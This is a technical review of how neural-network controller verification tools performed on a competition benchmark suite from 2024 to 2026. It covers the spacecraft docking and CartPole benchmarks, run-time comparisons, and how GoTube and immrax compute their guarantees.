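To bound the error, Flow* guesses an interval, say ±0.001, adds it to the polynomial and runs one more round. The new error is at most 0.00027. Because this fits inside the guess, the true motion must stay within ±0.001 of the polynomial. Further rounds shrink the bound towards 0.000185, while the true error is 0.000163. If the new interval did not fit inside the guess, Flow* would try a larger guess.

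The two parts of CROWN-Reach suit different hardware. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. Flow* runs on CPU cores because the number of terms in its polynomials varies and grows quickly. A polynomial of degree 4 in the quadrotor's twelve variables and time can have 2,380 terms. The competition server's published specification lists 64 cores but no GPU, so CROWN-Reach may have run there without its main advantage.

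It was still the strongest of the sound tools that year. For TORA's first controller it needed 12 boxes and 2.8 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 240 boxes and 184 seconds. On VerticalCAS it checks at each step that every state in the set leads to the same advisory, so it never has to follow two networks at once.

The developers also noted an error in the benchmark's description. According to the description, participants should multiply the output of both additional TORA controllers by 11, but for the sigmoid controller the competition used 22 × (output − 0.5). This scaling fits an output between 0 and 1, which suggests that the network ends in a sigmoid, not the tanh described.

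### How GoTube works

GoTube simulates the closed loop from many starting states and builds a tube around the trajectories, without enclosing the network or the plant's equations.

1. It treats the initial set as a ball and simulates the trajectory from the centre.
2. At each of a series of times, it searches for the trajectory that has moved farthest from the central one.
3. It enlarges this distance by a chosen tightness factor and uses the result as the tube's radius at that time.
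4. It keeps sampling until the probability that the tube contains every trajectory reaches a chosen confidence level.

A method of this kind also needs a limit on how fast nearby trajectories can move apart, because without one its results apply only to the starting states it sampled.

GoTube measures the tube at every time from the original starting states, so excess width does not carry over from one step to the next as it does in a set-based tool. CartPole has 500 control steps, and an excess of 1% per step would make a set-based tool's final set 145 times too wide. This is probably why GoTube was the only tool to verify CartPole for the full initial set, which took 40 seconds.

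GoTube needed less than 8 seconds for most other instances. It took longest on cruise control, at 90 seconds, although every sound tool verified that benchmark in 25 seconds or less. The developers don't explain why. They proved the spacecraft docking requirement only for an initial set with half the original radius. Their table also has a check mark for docking with the full initial set, but it means only that GoTube could compute the tube of trajectories, not that the spacecraft met its requirement.

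### What 90% confidence means

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results "impressive" but say that a comparison with the four sound tools "may not be fair", because GoTube's results hold only up to a confidence level. Shen and Chou likewise describe its guarantees as statistical rather than formal. GoTube's developers call their method "formal statistical verification". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the method gives a mathematical guarantee that is probabilistic.

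GoTube's probability comes from its random sampling. The plants and controllers in these benchmarks are nearly all deterministic, so a system either meets its requirement or does not. A confidence of 90% means that if someone ran GoTube many times with new random samples, at least nine in ten runs would produce a tube that contains every trajectory. It doesn't mean that 90% of the starting states are safe, that the system fails in one run out of ten, or that a system with a "verified" result has a 90% chance of being safe. That chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

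Ordinary random testing supports a weaker claim than GoTube's. If 230 random starting states all lead to safe runs, a tester can say with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of starting states are unsafe. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% takes about 2,300 runs. No number of runs can rule out a small unsafe region without some further assumption about the system. GoTube's claim covers every starting state, but it may be wrong.

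It is unclear from the report whether the 90% guarantee applies to the whole tube or to each time separately. If it applied separately to each of 30 times, the failure probabilities could add up to 3, which would leave no guarantee for the full run. A 90% guarantee for the run would then require about 99.7% at each time. The guarantee is also weaker because, for at least seven benchmarks, GoTube computes the tube only at selected times. It could therefore miss a robot hitting the corner of an obstacle between two of them. The sound tools for continuous-time plants cover the whole control period.

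GoTube verified 15 of the 23 instances for their full initial sets. If each tube had exactly a 10% chance of missing a trajectory, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 were complete would be only about 21%. The real chance may be much higher, since each tube has at least a 90% chance of being complete. An incomplete tube can also still lead to the right verdict.

In the competition, sound tools proved 14 of those 15 instances, all except CartPole, and agreed with GoTube on all seven violations. This is good evidence that GoTube's verdicts are reliable on small, smooth systems. GoTube was faster on these instances but showed little that the sound tools had not. Even for docking, JuliaReach proved the requirement for all the original positions and half the velocity range, which includes GoTube's reduced set if GoTube halved every variable's range.

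A quick statistical result is still useful for deciding where to spend effort. GoTube's developers suggest starting with a low confidence level and raising it only if the answer is "verified", because a higher level could not change "falsified" or "unknown" to "verified". For CartPole, the result suggests that the controller works and that the other tools failed because of overapproximation, but it isn't a proof. A sound tool can also be wrong if its code has a bug, but its verdict doesn't depend on random samples.

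### The navigation experiment

The navigation benchmark was designed to test whether training can make a controller easier to verify. The plant is a robot with four state variables: two position coordinates, heading and speed. The network controls how fast the heading and speed change, with both commands between −1 and 1. It acts every 0.2 seconds for 6 seconds, or 30 control steps.

The robot starts at rest with a heading of zero and an uncertain position, with each coordinate between 2.9 and 3.1. It must end in a square of side 1 centred on the origin, which is five times as wide as the starting square. An obstacle covers the area where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2, directly between the start and the goal.

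Two networks control the same robot, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The developers trained the standard one with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. They trained the robust one with set-based training, which represents the uncertainty about a state as a set and updates the weights using the whole set. This method came from supervised learning.

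A network trained this way should react similarly to similar states, so its output should vary less over the set that a verification tool has to enclose. ReachNN*'s developers had pursued the same effect in 2020 by replacing networks with imitations that respond less sharply to changes in input before verifying them.

The results have followed the same pattern in all three editions. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool has no result for that instance.

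| Tool | Standard, 2024 | Standard, 2025 | Standard, 2026 | Robust, 2024 | Robust, 2025 | Robust, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | U, 8.4 | V, 423 | V, 412 | V, 13.9 | V, 2.0 | V, 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | V, 130 | V, 129 | V, 135 | V, 20.7 | V, 20.9 | V, 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | Cannot verify | Cannot verify | Cannot verify | V, 4.5 | V, 5.2 | V, 7.6 |
| NNV | U | U | – | V, 1,903 | V, 405 | – |
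| immrax | – | – | – | – | V, 42.4 | V, 32.6 |
| GoTube, 90% confidence | V, 5.0 | – | – | V, 5.0 | – | – |

In 2024 CORA simulated the standard controller and found no violation, but could not prove that there was none. It proved this in 2025 by recursive splitting, which cuts a set into smaller parts and then cuts any part that is still too large. Manzanas Lopez (2025) counts this as the only instance that the returning tools newly verified that year. In 2025 the proof took 212 times as long as the one for the robust controller, and in 2026 it took 181 times as long.

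CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 40 × 16 = 640 boxes for the standard controller and 5 × 5 = 25 for the robust one. The run times differ only by a factor of six, probably because of the parallel hardware. If each box occupies one core, the 25 boxes leave most of the server's 64 cores idle, while the 640 boxes need ten rounds. Total computation would then differ by much more than a factor of six.

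immrax verified the robust controller with 225 boxes, but under its assumption that the network reacts continuously. The developers list no result for the standard controller, so it is unclear whether they tried it.

GoTube took 5 seconds on each controller. It never encloses the network, so it avoids the difficulty that set-based training is meant to reduce. CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers meet the requirement, so the controller trained without the set-based method was already safe. Set-based training made safety easier to prove, and some tools that could not verify the other controller verified the set-trained one in a few seconds.

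### How far the result generalises

The experiment compares one pair of networks on one plant. Because reinforcement learning depends on random choices, two networks trained by the same method can behave differently. The robust controller might, for example, steer the robot farther from the obstacle, which would make the proof easier even if the network were no less sensitive to its input. The reports give no figures for the distance from the obstacle, how well each controller drives, or the extra computation that set-based training requires.

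The agreement among the tools is stronger evidence. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV enclose networks in four different ways, and all found the robust controller easier to verify, so the difference comes from the networks and not from one tool's method. The agreement doesn't show that set-based training would produce a similar difference on another plant. A proper test would train several networks with each method, from different random starting points and on several plants, and compare driving performance as well as verification time. The competition has used the same two networks every year.

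Outside the competition, several tools support training controllers to be verifiable. immrax is designed so that a training algorithm can differentiate through the whole reachability computation, which shows how each weight affects the size of the computed reachable set. Li and colleagues describe two other approaches. One alternates between training and searching for violations, and adds each violation to the training data. The other trains the controller directly on the bounds that α,β-CROWN computes.

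Shen and Chou go further than the navigation experiment by adding a penalty to the training objective for large reachable sets over several steps. They gradually increase the horizon and the uncertainty during training. Set-based training, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe it, works on the set around a given state, whereas a penalty on the reachable set also covers how errors build up in the loop. Shen and Chou argue that developers who verify only after training may have to repeat the whole cycle each time a proof fails. They apply the method to robots that push objects and to quadrotors, including tests on real hardware.

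## Spacecraft docking and CartPole, still unsolved in 2026

By 2026, sound tools had solved ten of the twelve benchmarks. The other two, spacecraft docking and CartPole, have only four state variables each, a third as many as the quadrotor. In docking, the spacecraft can start so close to its speed limit that even a small overapproximation can prevent a proof. In CartPole, the network acts 500 times, ten times as often as in any other benchmark, so small errors can build up over many more steps.

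### The docking benchmark

A spacecraft called the deputy approaches a passive one called the chief. The state consists of the deputy's position relative to the chief along two axes, sx and sy, and its velocity along each. The plant is a linear approximation of relative motion in orbit:

sx″ = 3n²·sx + 2n·sy′ + u1/m, sy″ = −2n·sx′ + u2/m,

where n = 0.001027 radians per second, m = 12 kg, and u1 and u2 are the thrusts. The orbital terms are tiny, below 0.001 m/s² at the distances and speeds in the initial set, so the deputy moves in almost a straight line unless it fires its thrusters.

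The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. It sets the thrusts once a second for 40 seconds, or 40 control steps. Throughout that time the deputy must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

√(sx′² + sy′²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(sx² + sy²).

The speed limit is 0.51 m/s at a distance of 150 metres and 0.40 m/s at 99 metres. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component starts between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

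### Results on docking

No tool has verified this initial set or found a violation in it. The table lists what the tools have achieved.

| Tool | Edition | Positions (m) | Velocities (m/s) | Share of the volume | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 2022 to 2026 | Full | Full | 100% | Unknown each year |
| POLAR | 2022 | Four corner boxes, 4 wide | 0.04 wide | 0.025% in total | Unknown, no violation found |
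| JuliaReach | 2022 and 2023 | 87 to 89 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.0004% | Verified in 1 s or less |
| JuliaReach | 2024 to 2026 | Full | −0.14 to 0.14 | 25% | Verified in 4 to 8 s |
| GoTube | 2024 | Half the radius | Half the radius | About 6% | Verified in 54 s, at 90% confidence |

NNV's developers tried docking in 2022 and 2023 without success. CROWN-Reach has results for the other eleven benchmarks, but neither it nor immrax has any for docking. File formats may have contributed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote in 2024 that software frameworks store the network's input and output transformations differently, and gave docking as their example.

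In 2024, JuliaReach verified a set about 64,000 times larger in volume than the one it verified in 2022 and 2023, although its developers had loosened the error tolerance from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.5 and lowered the polynomial order in time. The earlier set was therefore far below the tool's limit. The developers report no attempt between half the velocity range and the full range, so the largest set that JuliaReach can verify is unknown.

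CORA's time on docking rose from 11 seconds on its developers' laptop in 2022 to between 74 and 100 seconds on the server since 2023. The verdict has not changed, so more computation of the same kind has apparently not helped.

### Two explanations for the failure

According to Sasaki and colleagues, docking remains unsolved because of its "nonlinear safety specification", the only one in the competition. They describe the plant and the controller as comparatively simple. In the same report, CORA's developers instead say it is unsolved because "the reachable set explodes over time", even though simulations look stable.

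The second explanation fits CORA's results better. CORA computes the reachable set before it checks the speed limit, so a complicated limit cannot make the set grow. The plot of the deputy's position along one axis needs a scale from −50 to 200 metres. A deputy that obeyed the limit could move at most about 21 metres in 40 seconds, so this coordinate would stay between 49 and 127 metres.

Most of the growth probably comes from enclosing the network's 512 tanh neurons over a wide range of inputs, since a tool can move a set through a linear plant with almost no error. Errors in the thrust accumulate twice, first in the velocity and then in the position. If an analysis allowed a thrust error of ±1 newton, independent of the state, the position would be uncertain by ±67 metres after 40 seconds. The plot suggests errors of about that size.

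The nonlinear limit does take time to check. In Manzanas Lopez (2022), CORA's log for docking shows 4.2 seconds to compute the reachable set and 5.3 seconds to check it. CORA's check took less than half a second on every other benchmark. But JuliaReach and GoTube both successfully checked the same limit on smaller sets.

A tool could also replace the nonlinear limit with linear constraints. The distance to the chief is never less than (sx + sy)/√2, so the tool can safely use this linear expression instead of the distance, then replace the circle of permitted velocities with a regular 32-sided polygon inside it. Any state that satisfies the resulting 32 linear inequalities also obeys the original limit. At the most critical starting state, the replacement lowers the limit by only about 0.002 m/s. The competition reports do not describe this reformulation, but these tools routinely check linear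 constraints.

### The margin at the worst starting corner

The benchmark's definition suggests a third difficulty, though the following calculation does not come from the competition reports. The speed limit is lowest where the deputy is closest, at sx = sy = 70 metres. The highest starting speed is 0.28 m/s along both axes.

- Speed: 0.28 × √2 = 0.396 m/s.
- Limit: 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 70 × √2 = 0.403 m/s.

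The margin is 0.007 m/s, less than 2% of the speed limit. If the deputy is heading for the chief, the margin shrinks because the limit falls as the deputy gets closer. With its thrusters off, the deputy would exceed the limit after about 11 seconds.

Staying under the speed limit takes less than 0.01 newtons of steady braking. The difficulty is proving that the network brakes. If the computed range of commands wrongly includes a push of only about 0.06 newtons along each axis for the first second, the computed speed already exceeds the limit.

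JuliaReach's reduced set avoids this corner. With half the velocity range, the highest starting speed is 0.198 m/s, which is below the speed limit's constant term of 0.2 m/s and so allowed at any distance. The margin at the nearest corner is 0.205 m/s, about 28 times as large as for the full set. JuliaReach has verified 25% of the volume, probably the easiest part.

POLAR's plots suggest that the margin may stay small later in the run. One of its corner boxes starts at 102 to 106 metres on each axis. The plot's axis begins at 88 metres, so the nearest states in the computed set have apparently moved 12 to 14 metres inwards in 40 seconds. That is 0.30 to 0.35 m/s along each axis, and the limit at those distances allows about 0.34 m/s. Part of the movement may be overapproximation, so the real deputy could be slower. If it does approach at nearly the permitted speed, every stage of the proof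 needs high precision.

The margin supports both explanations in part. The shape of the limit is easy to handle, but its position leaves little room for a growing reachable set. The small margin also means the requirement could be false for a few starting states near the corners. POLAR's developers found no violation in the four corner boxes they analysed, and JuliaReach's developers say simulations indicate a correct controller, but neither result rules out a violation.

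### The CartPole benchmark

In CartPole, added in 2024, a cart on a rail must keep a pole upright. The network's output multiplies an acceleration of 2 m/s², so tools no longer have to follow a switch between two full-strength pushes, as they did in the 2019 cart-pole benchmark.

The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The position starts within 0.1 metres of the centre, the angle within 0.1 radians of upright, and both velocities between −0.05 and 0.05. The network acts every 0.02 seconds. From 8 to 10 seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay between −0.001 and 0.001.

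A proof therefore has to cover 500 control steps, and the computed set has to become 100 times narrower in position and angle during the first 400. The quadrotor's set has to become only about seven times narrower in altitude.

The plant is also unstable. With the benchmark's constants, a small uncorrected tilt grows by about 11% in each control period and by a factor of about 230 in a second. The controller prevents this by responding to the tilt. If a tool loses the dependence of the command on the tilt, the reachable set it computes will grow at roughly the uncontrolled rate.

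### Why the number of control steps matters

If enclosing the network and reshaping the set add a fixed percentage of excess width at every control step, the excess compounds as follows.

| Excess per step | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.05 times too wide | 1.65 times |
| 0.5% | 1.28 times | 12 times |
| 1% | 1.64 times | 145 times |
| 2% | 2.7 times | about 20,000 times |

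If a proof can tolerate a final set twice as wide as the true one, each step can add about 1.4% of excess width in a 50-step analysis, but only 0.14% in a 500-step analysis.

If the controller narrowed the set 100-fold at an even rate over 400 steps, each step would narrow it by 1.1%. An excess of 1% per step would almost cancel this, leaving the set at about half its starting width instead of a hundredth.

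The table probably overstates the effect of frequent control in one respect. A command that lasts 0.02 seconds moves the plant less than one that lasts 0.1 seconds, so an error in the enclosed command has less effect per step. Errors from reshaping the set do not shrink in the same way, as the oscillator example showed for plain boxes.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspected in 2024 that frequent control steps may make the analysis more conservative, and Sasaki and colleagues repeat this explanation. The reports include no experiment that tests it. A simple test would be to run the same tools on the same plant with controllers trained for several control periods.

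### Results on CartPole

CORA is the only sound tool with a proof for any part of the initial set. In 2024 its developers verified "a smaller initial set" in 26 seconds without giving its size. Their plot spans about 0.02 metres in position and 0.01 radians in angle, so the set was probably very small. In 2025 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave the size as 40% of the original radius in every dimension, and the proof took 241 seconds. The same set took 227 seconds in 2026.

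The reduced set has 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume. CORA proved that every state in it settles within 0.001 of the target and stays there, so a sound tool can handle 500 steps. The difficulty comes from combining that many steps with a wide initial set.

CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on CartPole in all three editions from 2024 to 2026, after 6.2, 6.4 and 6.5 seconds. Its table called the benchmark CartPole in 2024 and "Balancing" in 2025 and 2026. These are almost certainly the same problem, because the run times are similar, the "reach" label is the same, and the tool has no other row for CartPole. Its developers do not say how many steps the analysis completed or whether they tried splitting the initial set.

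NNV has no verdict on CartPole, and JuliaReach and immrax have no results for it. The only verdict for the full set is still GoTube's statistical one from 2024.

### Splitting the initial set

Splitting is the obvious remedy to try first, since it already worked for CORA on the standard navigation controller.

Covering CartPole's initial set with boxes of the size that CORA has verified would take 81 boxes, three along each dimension. Verifying them one after another at 227 seconds each would take about five hours. This estimate is optimistic, because CORA's verified box is presumably centred on the upright position, and boxes farther out may be harder to verify. Even so, the computing time is short enough that it is surprising no one has reported trying this.

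Splitting helps less under the fixed percentage in the table above, because halving a box would only halve the final width. Removing a 145-fold excess would then take 145 pieces along each of four dimensions, or about 440 million boxes. Much of the error from enclosing a smooth network shrinks faster than the box does, so the number of boxes actually needed should lie between the two estimates.

JuliaReach's developers report no splitting for docking, although they use it on several other benchmarks. Splitting the docking set into ten parts along every dimension would produce 10,000 boxes. At 7.5 seconds each, these would take about 21 hours in sequence, or 20 minutes on 64 cores under ideal conditions. Most boxes would have a comfortable margin, so a tool could use larger boxes there and the finest splitting only at the corners. The run could also reveal a violation if one exists.

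### Proving that the system stays safe

Manzanas Lopez suggests a different kind of proof, the barrier certificate. The tool looks for a boundary that the system can never cross, rather than following a set of states through time. This gives guarantees without a time limit, and it could help here because errors would not accumulate.

In docking, the speed limit could serve as the boundary. The tool would have to show that when the deputy is at the limit, the network's thrust makes its speed fall at least as fast as the limit does. This requires only one evaluation of the network for each state on the boundary, a kind of problem that tools for standalone networks handle well.

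The thrust stays constant for a second, so the deputy could cross the boundary before the next measurement. The proof would therefore need a slightly stricter limit as its boundary, and that limit would have to fit inside the 0.007 m/s margin at the worst corner. The controller would also have to behave well in boundary states that the deputy never reaches from the initial set, which its training does not guarantee.

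If a tool could show that a small region around CartPole's upright position lies within the target and that the system never leaves it once inside, it would only need to show that the system reaches this region. The analysis could then skip the final 100 steps (two seconds), and more if the pole settles early. It would still have to carry the full initial set through the earlier steps.

### Changing the analysis or the controller

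Tools could also reshape their sets less often, as OVERT's developers did in 2020. If a tool reshaped CartPole's set every ten control steps, the number of conversions would fall from 500 to 50, but the expressions it carries between conversions would grow and take longer to process.

Making the CartPole controller act less often would shorten the proof but make the control problem harder. If it acted every 0.1 seconds, a small uncorrected tilt would grow by about 72% between commands, compared with 11% now.

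Another option is to train the controller for verification, as in the navigation experiment. A docking controller trained to slow down earlier would leave a larger margin during the approach, but not at the first instant, when the margin depends only on the initial set and the limit. A proof for a retrained controller would help an engineer who is free to replace the network, but the two existing benchmarks would remain unsolved.

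## 2025 and 2026: the same twelve benchmarks run again

The organisers reused the 2024 suite in 2025 and again in 2026, with the same requirements, initial sets and server. Sasaki and colleagues explain that several benchmarks remain open and that a stable suite lets the community track progress from year to year. The reruns therefore give the record's cleanest comparison over time, and they show almost no change in what the tools can prove.

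Five tools took part in 2025. GoTube left after a single edition, and immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, joined CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV. NNV, the only tool that had entered every edition, was absent in 2026, which left four.

### The 2026 verdicts

The table gives times in seconds, with V for verified, F for falsified and U for unknown. A dash means the tool has no result. immrax analyses a different control loop from the other three, so its verdicts apply to a slightly different problem.

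| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | V, 3.2 | V, 2.9 | V, 0.12 | V, 0.5 |
| TORA, first controller | V, 9.0 | V, 2.9 | – | V, 65.6 |
| TORA, ReLU-tanh | V, 2.4 | V, 5.9 | V, 0.04 | V, 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid | V, 4.7 | V, 7.1 | V, 0.04 | V, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | V, 8.0 | V, 10.5 | – | V, 7.1 |
| VerticalCAS, 8 cases | 3 V, 5 F, 0.7 in total | 3 V, 5 F, 1.3 in total | – | 2 V, 2 F, 0.02 in total |
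| Single pendulum | V, 4.1 | V, 0.6 | F, 0.03 | V, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | U, 5.6 | V, 67.3 | – | V, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | F, 5.6 | F, 1.2 | – | F, 0.4 |
| Airplane | F, 6.8 | F, 6.1 | – | F, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | V, 5.2 | V, 3.2 | F in the table, V in the text, 0.9 | V, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | V, 33.4 | V, 3,466 | – | U, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | U, 95.0 | – | – | U, 7.5 |
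| Navigation, standard | V, 411.6 | V, 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | V, 2.3 | V, 22.5 | V, 32.6 | V, 7.6 |
| CartPole | V for a reduced initial set, 227.2 | U, 6.5 | – | – |

CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23 instances for the full initial set, CORA settled 20 and JuliaReach settled 15. CROWN-Reach settled every instance that any other tool settled, as it had in 2024. The other tools' results are still useful as independent checks.

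The four returning tools gained one verdict between 2024 and 2025, CORA's proof for the standard navigation controller. Their 2026 verdicts are identical to those of 2025 in all 68 rows of their tables, though Sasaki and colleagues describe them as "essentially unchanged".

The tools may still have improved. CROWN-Reach has only docking and CartPole left to solve, so a moderate gain in precision would not change its verdicts. JuliaReach and CORA had more room to improve, since each still failed on instances that another tool had proved. Their lack of new verdicts in 2026 is therefore stronger evidence that little changed that year.

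### How much run times vary by chance

CROWN-Reach's results show roughly how noisy the timings are. Its developers describe the same splits in all three reports from 2024 to 2026, so its times should differ only for incidental reasons. It took 68.5, 66.7 and 67.3 seconds on the less robust double pendulum controller, and its quadrotor times differ by less than 1%. The relative variation is larger on instances that take only a few seconds, such as TORA's sigmoid controller, which took 6.2, 5.3 and 7.1 seconds.

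A change of about a third could therefore be noise in a short run, but probably isn't in a run of several minutes. The published times also come from runs that the teams accepted. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that developers can inspect the results and the log after a run, revise their submission and repeat the process before they publish.

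### JuliaReach's rewritten libraries

JuliaReach had the largest speed gains in 2026. Its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, partly because recent updates to the Julia compiler, such as new array implementations, had made the old code much slower. The polynomial orders, error tolerances and splits are the same in all three years, so differences in the times below reflect the software rather than the tuning.

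| Instance | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA, first controller | 184.3 s | 232.1 s | 65.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 1,520 s | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Single pendulum | 14.0 s | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Unicycle | 36.7 s | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Airplane | 2.4 s | 4.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | 4.5 s | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Docking, reduced initial set | 4.0 s | 4.5 s | 7.5 s |
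| Navigation, robust | 4.5 s | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |

The two longest instances took longer in 2025 than in 2024, by 26% for TORA and 58% for the double pendulum. The compiler changes probably explain this, although Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did not comment on the slowdown in their 2025 report. Part of the 2026 speedup therefore makes up for the 2025 slowdown. In 2026 the double pendulum proof ran 2.9 times as fast as in 2025 but only 1.8 times as fast as in 2024. For TORA the factors were 3.5 and 2.8. The unicycle proof got faster in both years, so the compiler did not slow everything down.

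JuliaReach took longer on three short instances in 2026, and the increases for docking and navigation exceed the noise in CROWN-Reach's times. Julia compiles code when a program first uses it, so the new libraries may add a fixed delay that matters only in short runs. JuliaReach's total time over the whole suite fell from about 45 minutes in 2025 to 16 minutes in 2026.

### NNV's last results so far

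NNV settled the same 15 instances in 2025 as in 2024, but some of its proofs were much faster. The time for the single pendulum fell from 471 to 99 seconds, for TORA's ReLU-tanh controller from 282 to 64, for its sigmoid controller from 411 to 118, and for the robust navigation controller from 1,903 to 405.

NNV splits the initial set on all four of these instances, into as many as 1,400 boxes for the single pendulum. It was slightly slower than before on cruise control and TORA's first controller, for which its developers report no splitting. The speedup therefore probably came from how NNV processes many boxes, for instance by running more of them in parallel. Tighter enclosures of the network or the plant would probably allow fewer boxes, but the reported splits for the single pendulum and TORA are unchanged.

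Sasaki and colleagues do not explain why NNV was absent in 2026, although three of them work at Vanderbilt University, where NNV's developers are based. No verdicts were lost, since other sound tools have settled all 15 instances. But NNV was the only tool that enclosed networks with star sets, so its absence removed one independent check on the others.

### The double pendulum

The double pendulum's less robust controller is the only instance in 2026 on which CORA failed and another sound tool proved the full requirement. Each of the pendulum's two links is 0.5 metres long with a mass of 0.5 kilograms at its end. If θ1 and θ2 are the links' angles from upright, T1 and T2 the torques that the network sets, and δ = θ2 − θ1, the acceleration of the first link is

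θ1″ = [4 sin θ1 − 2 cos δ · sin θ2 + sin δ · (θ2′² + cos δ · θ1′²) + 8(T1 − cos δ · T2)] / (1 + sin² δ).

The first two terms come from gravity, the next from the links swinging each other, and the last from the torques. This expression is harder to enclose than the single pendulum's because its numerator contains products of speeds and angles, and the whole expression is divided by a quantity that depends on the state. A tool has to approximate the quotient as well as the sines and cosines.

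Both links start 57 to 74 degrees from upright and are falling outwards. The initial set is 0.3 wide in every variable, compared with 0.175 by 0.2 for the single pendulum.

For the more robust controller, the limits are −1.5 and 1.5 for all four variables. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found a violation from the upper corner of the initial set, where every variable equals 1.3. JuliaReach's run breaks the requirement within the first 18 of the 20 control periods.

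At a constant speed of 1.3 radians per second, the angles would pass 1.5 after 0.15 seconds, or eight periods of 0.02 seconds. The network evidently slows the fall. CORA's plot of the violating run it found shows the two angular speeds, and the axis for the first link reaches −2. The network therefore probably swings the first link back too fast, past the lower speed limit of −1.5. Because the limits apply to speeds as well as angles, a controller that reacts more strongly could easily fail in this way, even if it is labelled "more robust".

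**The less robust controller.** Both tools that proved the requirement had to split the initial set.

| Tool | Pieces per variable (θ1, θ2, θ1′, θ2′) | Boxes | Time in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67 s |
| JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 825 s |

CROWN-Reach divided the angles most finely, while JuliaReach did so for the speed of the second link. The reports include no explanation for either choice. Since the plant and the network are the same, the difference must come from the tools' sources of error or from trial and error by their developers.

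CROWN-Reach's lead comes mostly from parallel computing. JuliaReach spends about 11 seconds on each of its 72 boxes. If it analysed them one after another, as it does for TORA, spreading them across the server's 64 cores could ideally finish them in two rounds, or about 23 seconds. CROWN-Reach would need four rounds for its 225 boxes at one box per core, or about 17 seconds per box. By this estimate, JuliaReach needs fewer boxes and less computation for each, but takes longer overall.

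CORA returned "unknown" in all three years, after 5.8, 4.2 and 5.6 seconds. Its developers describe no splitting on this instance. The recursive splitting that gave them the navigation proof might well work here too, and this is the instance in the suite where CORA is most likely to gain a verdict.

### How immrax encloses a system

*immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) builds a larger system, called an embedding system, whose state describes an entire set. It follows one trajectory of that system, while the other tools compute a new set for each piece of the run. The underlying interval analysis is implemented in JAX, a Python framework that compiles numerical code and can run it on a GPU.

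The simplest version uses a box. The embedding system has two variables for each variable of the original system, the box's lower and upper bounds on that variable.

1. For an upper wall, take all states that lie on that wall and find the fastest rate at which the variable could increase there. Move the wall at that speed or faster.
2. For a lower wall, do the same with the fastest rate of decrease.
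3. Integrate these wall speeds over the horizon as an ordinary differential equation.

A real trajectory could leave the box only by crossing a wall, and no state on a wall moves outward faster than the wall does. The box therefore contains every trajectory that started inside it, and a single run of the embedding system covers the whole initial set.

For example, suppose the plant is x′ = x + u and the controller is u = −2x. The closed loop is x′ = −x, so every state shrinks towards zero. Suppose also that the walls of the box start at −1 and 1. If a tool bounds the command over the whole box, the command can be as high as 2, so the upper wall moves outwards at a speed of 3, and after one second the box is about 20 times as wide. If it instead bounds the command on each wall separately, the command on the upper wall is −2, so that wall moves inwards at a speed of 1. The box then shrinks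 to 37% of its width in one second, which matches the true range of states.

immrax uses this idea for cruise control. The tool bounds the network with CROWN and uses the resulting linear functions to compute the wall speeds. The proof took 0.12 seconds in 2026.

Boxes still suffer from the wrapping effect. On the undamped oscillator from the start of this reference, the embedding system's box grows wider by a factor of e (about 2.72) every second. The same rate results, in the limit, from enclosing the set in a new upright box more and more often. At that rate, an initial half-width of 0.01 would grow by a factor of about 148 over TORA's five-second horizon, to about 1.5, while the goal box has a half-width of 0.15.

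immrax's developers therefore used a newer method for TORA, the pendulum, attitude control and navigation, based on polytopes, shapes bounded by flat faces. immrax stores each face as a linear inequality and lets the faces turn with the motion near a central trajectory. On the oscillator, the faces would rotate with the states and the set would not grow. CROWN gives two bounds with the same slope for each command, so the network becomes a linear function plus an error interval. Only this error and the nonlinear part of the plant push the faces outwards.

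The two smaller TORA proofs took 0.04 seconds each, against 2 to 7 seconds for CORA and CROWN-Reach. Navigation took 33 seconds, even with a split initial set. The tool has no results for the double pendulum, the quadrotor or any of the other large or long problems, so there is little evidence yet of how it scales beyond small plants.

### Continuous feedback changes the question

immrax assumes a network that reacts continuously, while the benchmarks specify sample-and-hold. Neither version is always the easier one to satisfy, as a plant with one variable shows. Let x′ = u, with x starting at 1.

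| Controller | Time between readings | Continuous feedback | Sample-and-hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u = −2x | 0.05 s | x = 0.368 after 0.5 s | x = 0.349 after 0.5 s |
| u = −3x | 1 s | x shrinks 20-fold per second | x doubles in size and changes sign every second |

If the requirement were that x be below 0.36 after half a second, the first controller would pass with sample-and-hold and fail with continuous feedback. The held command is computed from a slightly earlier and larger x, so it pushes harder. With the second controller, the delay is long enough to make the system unstable, although continuous feedback is safe.

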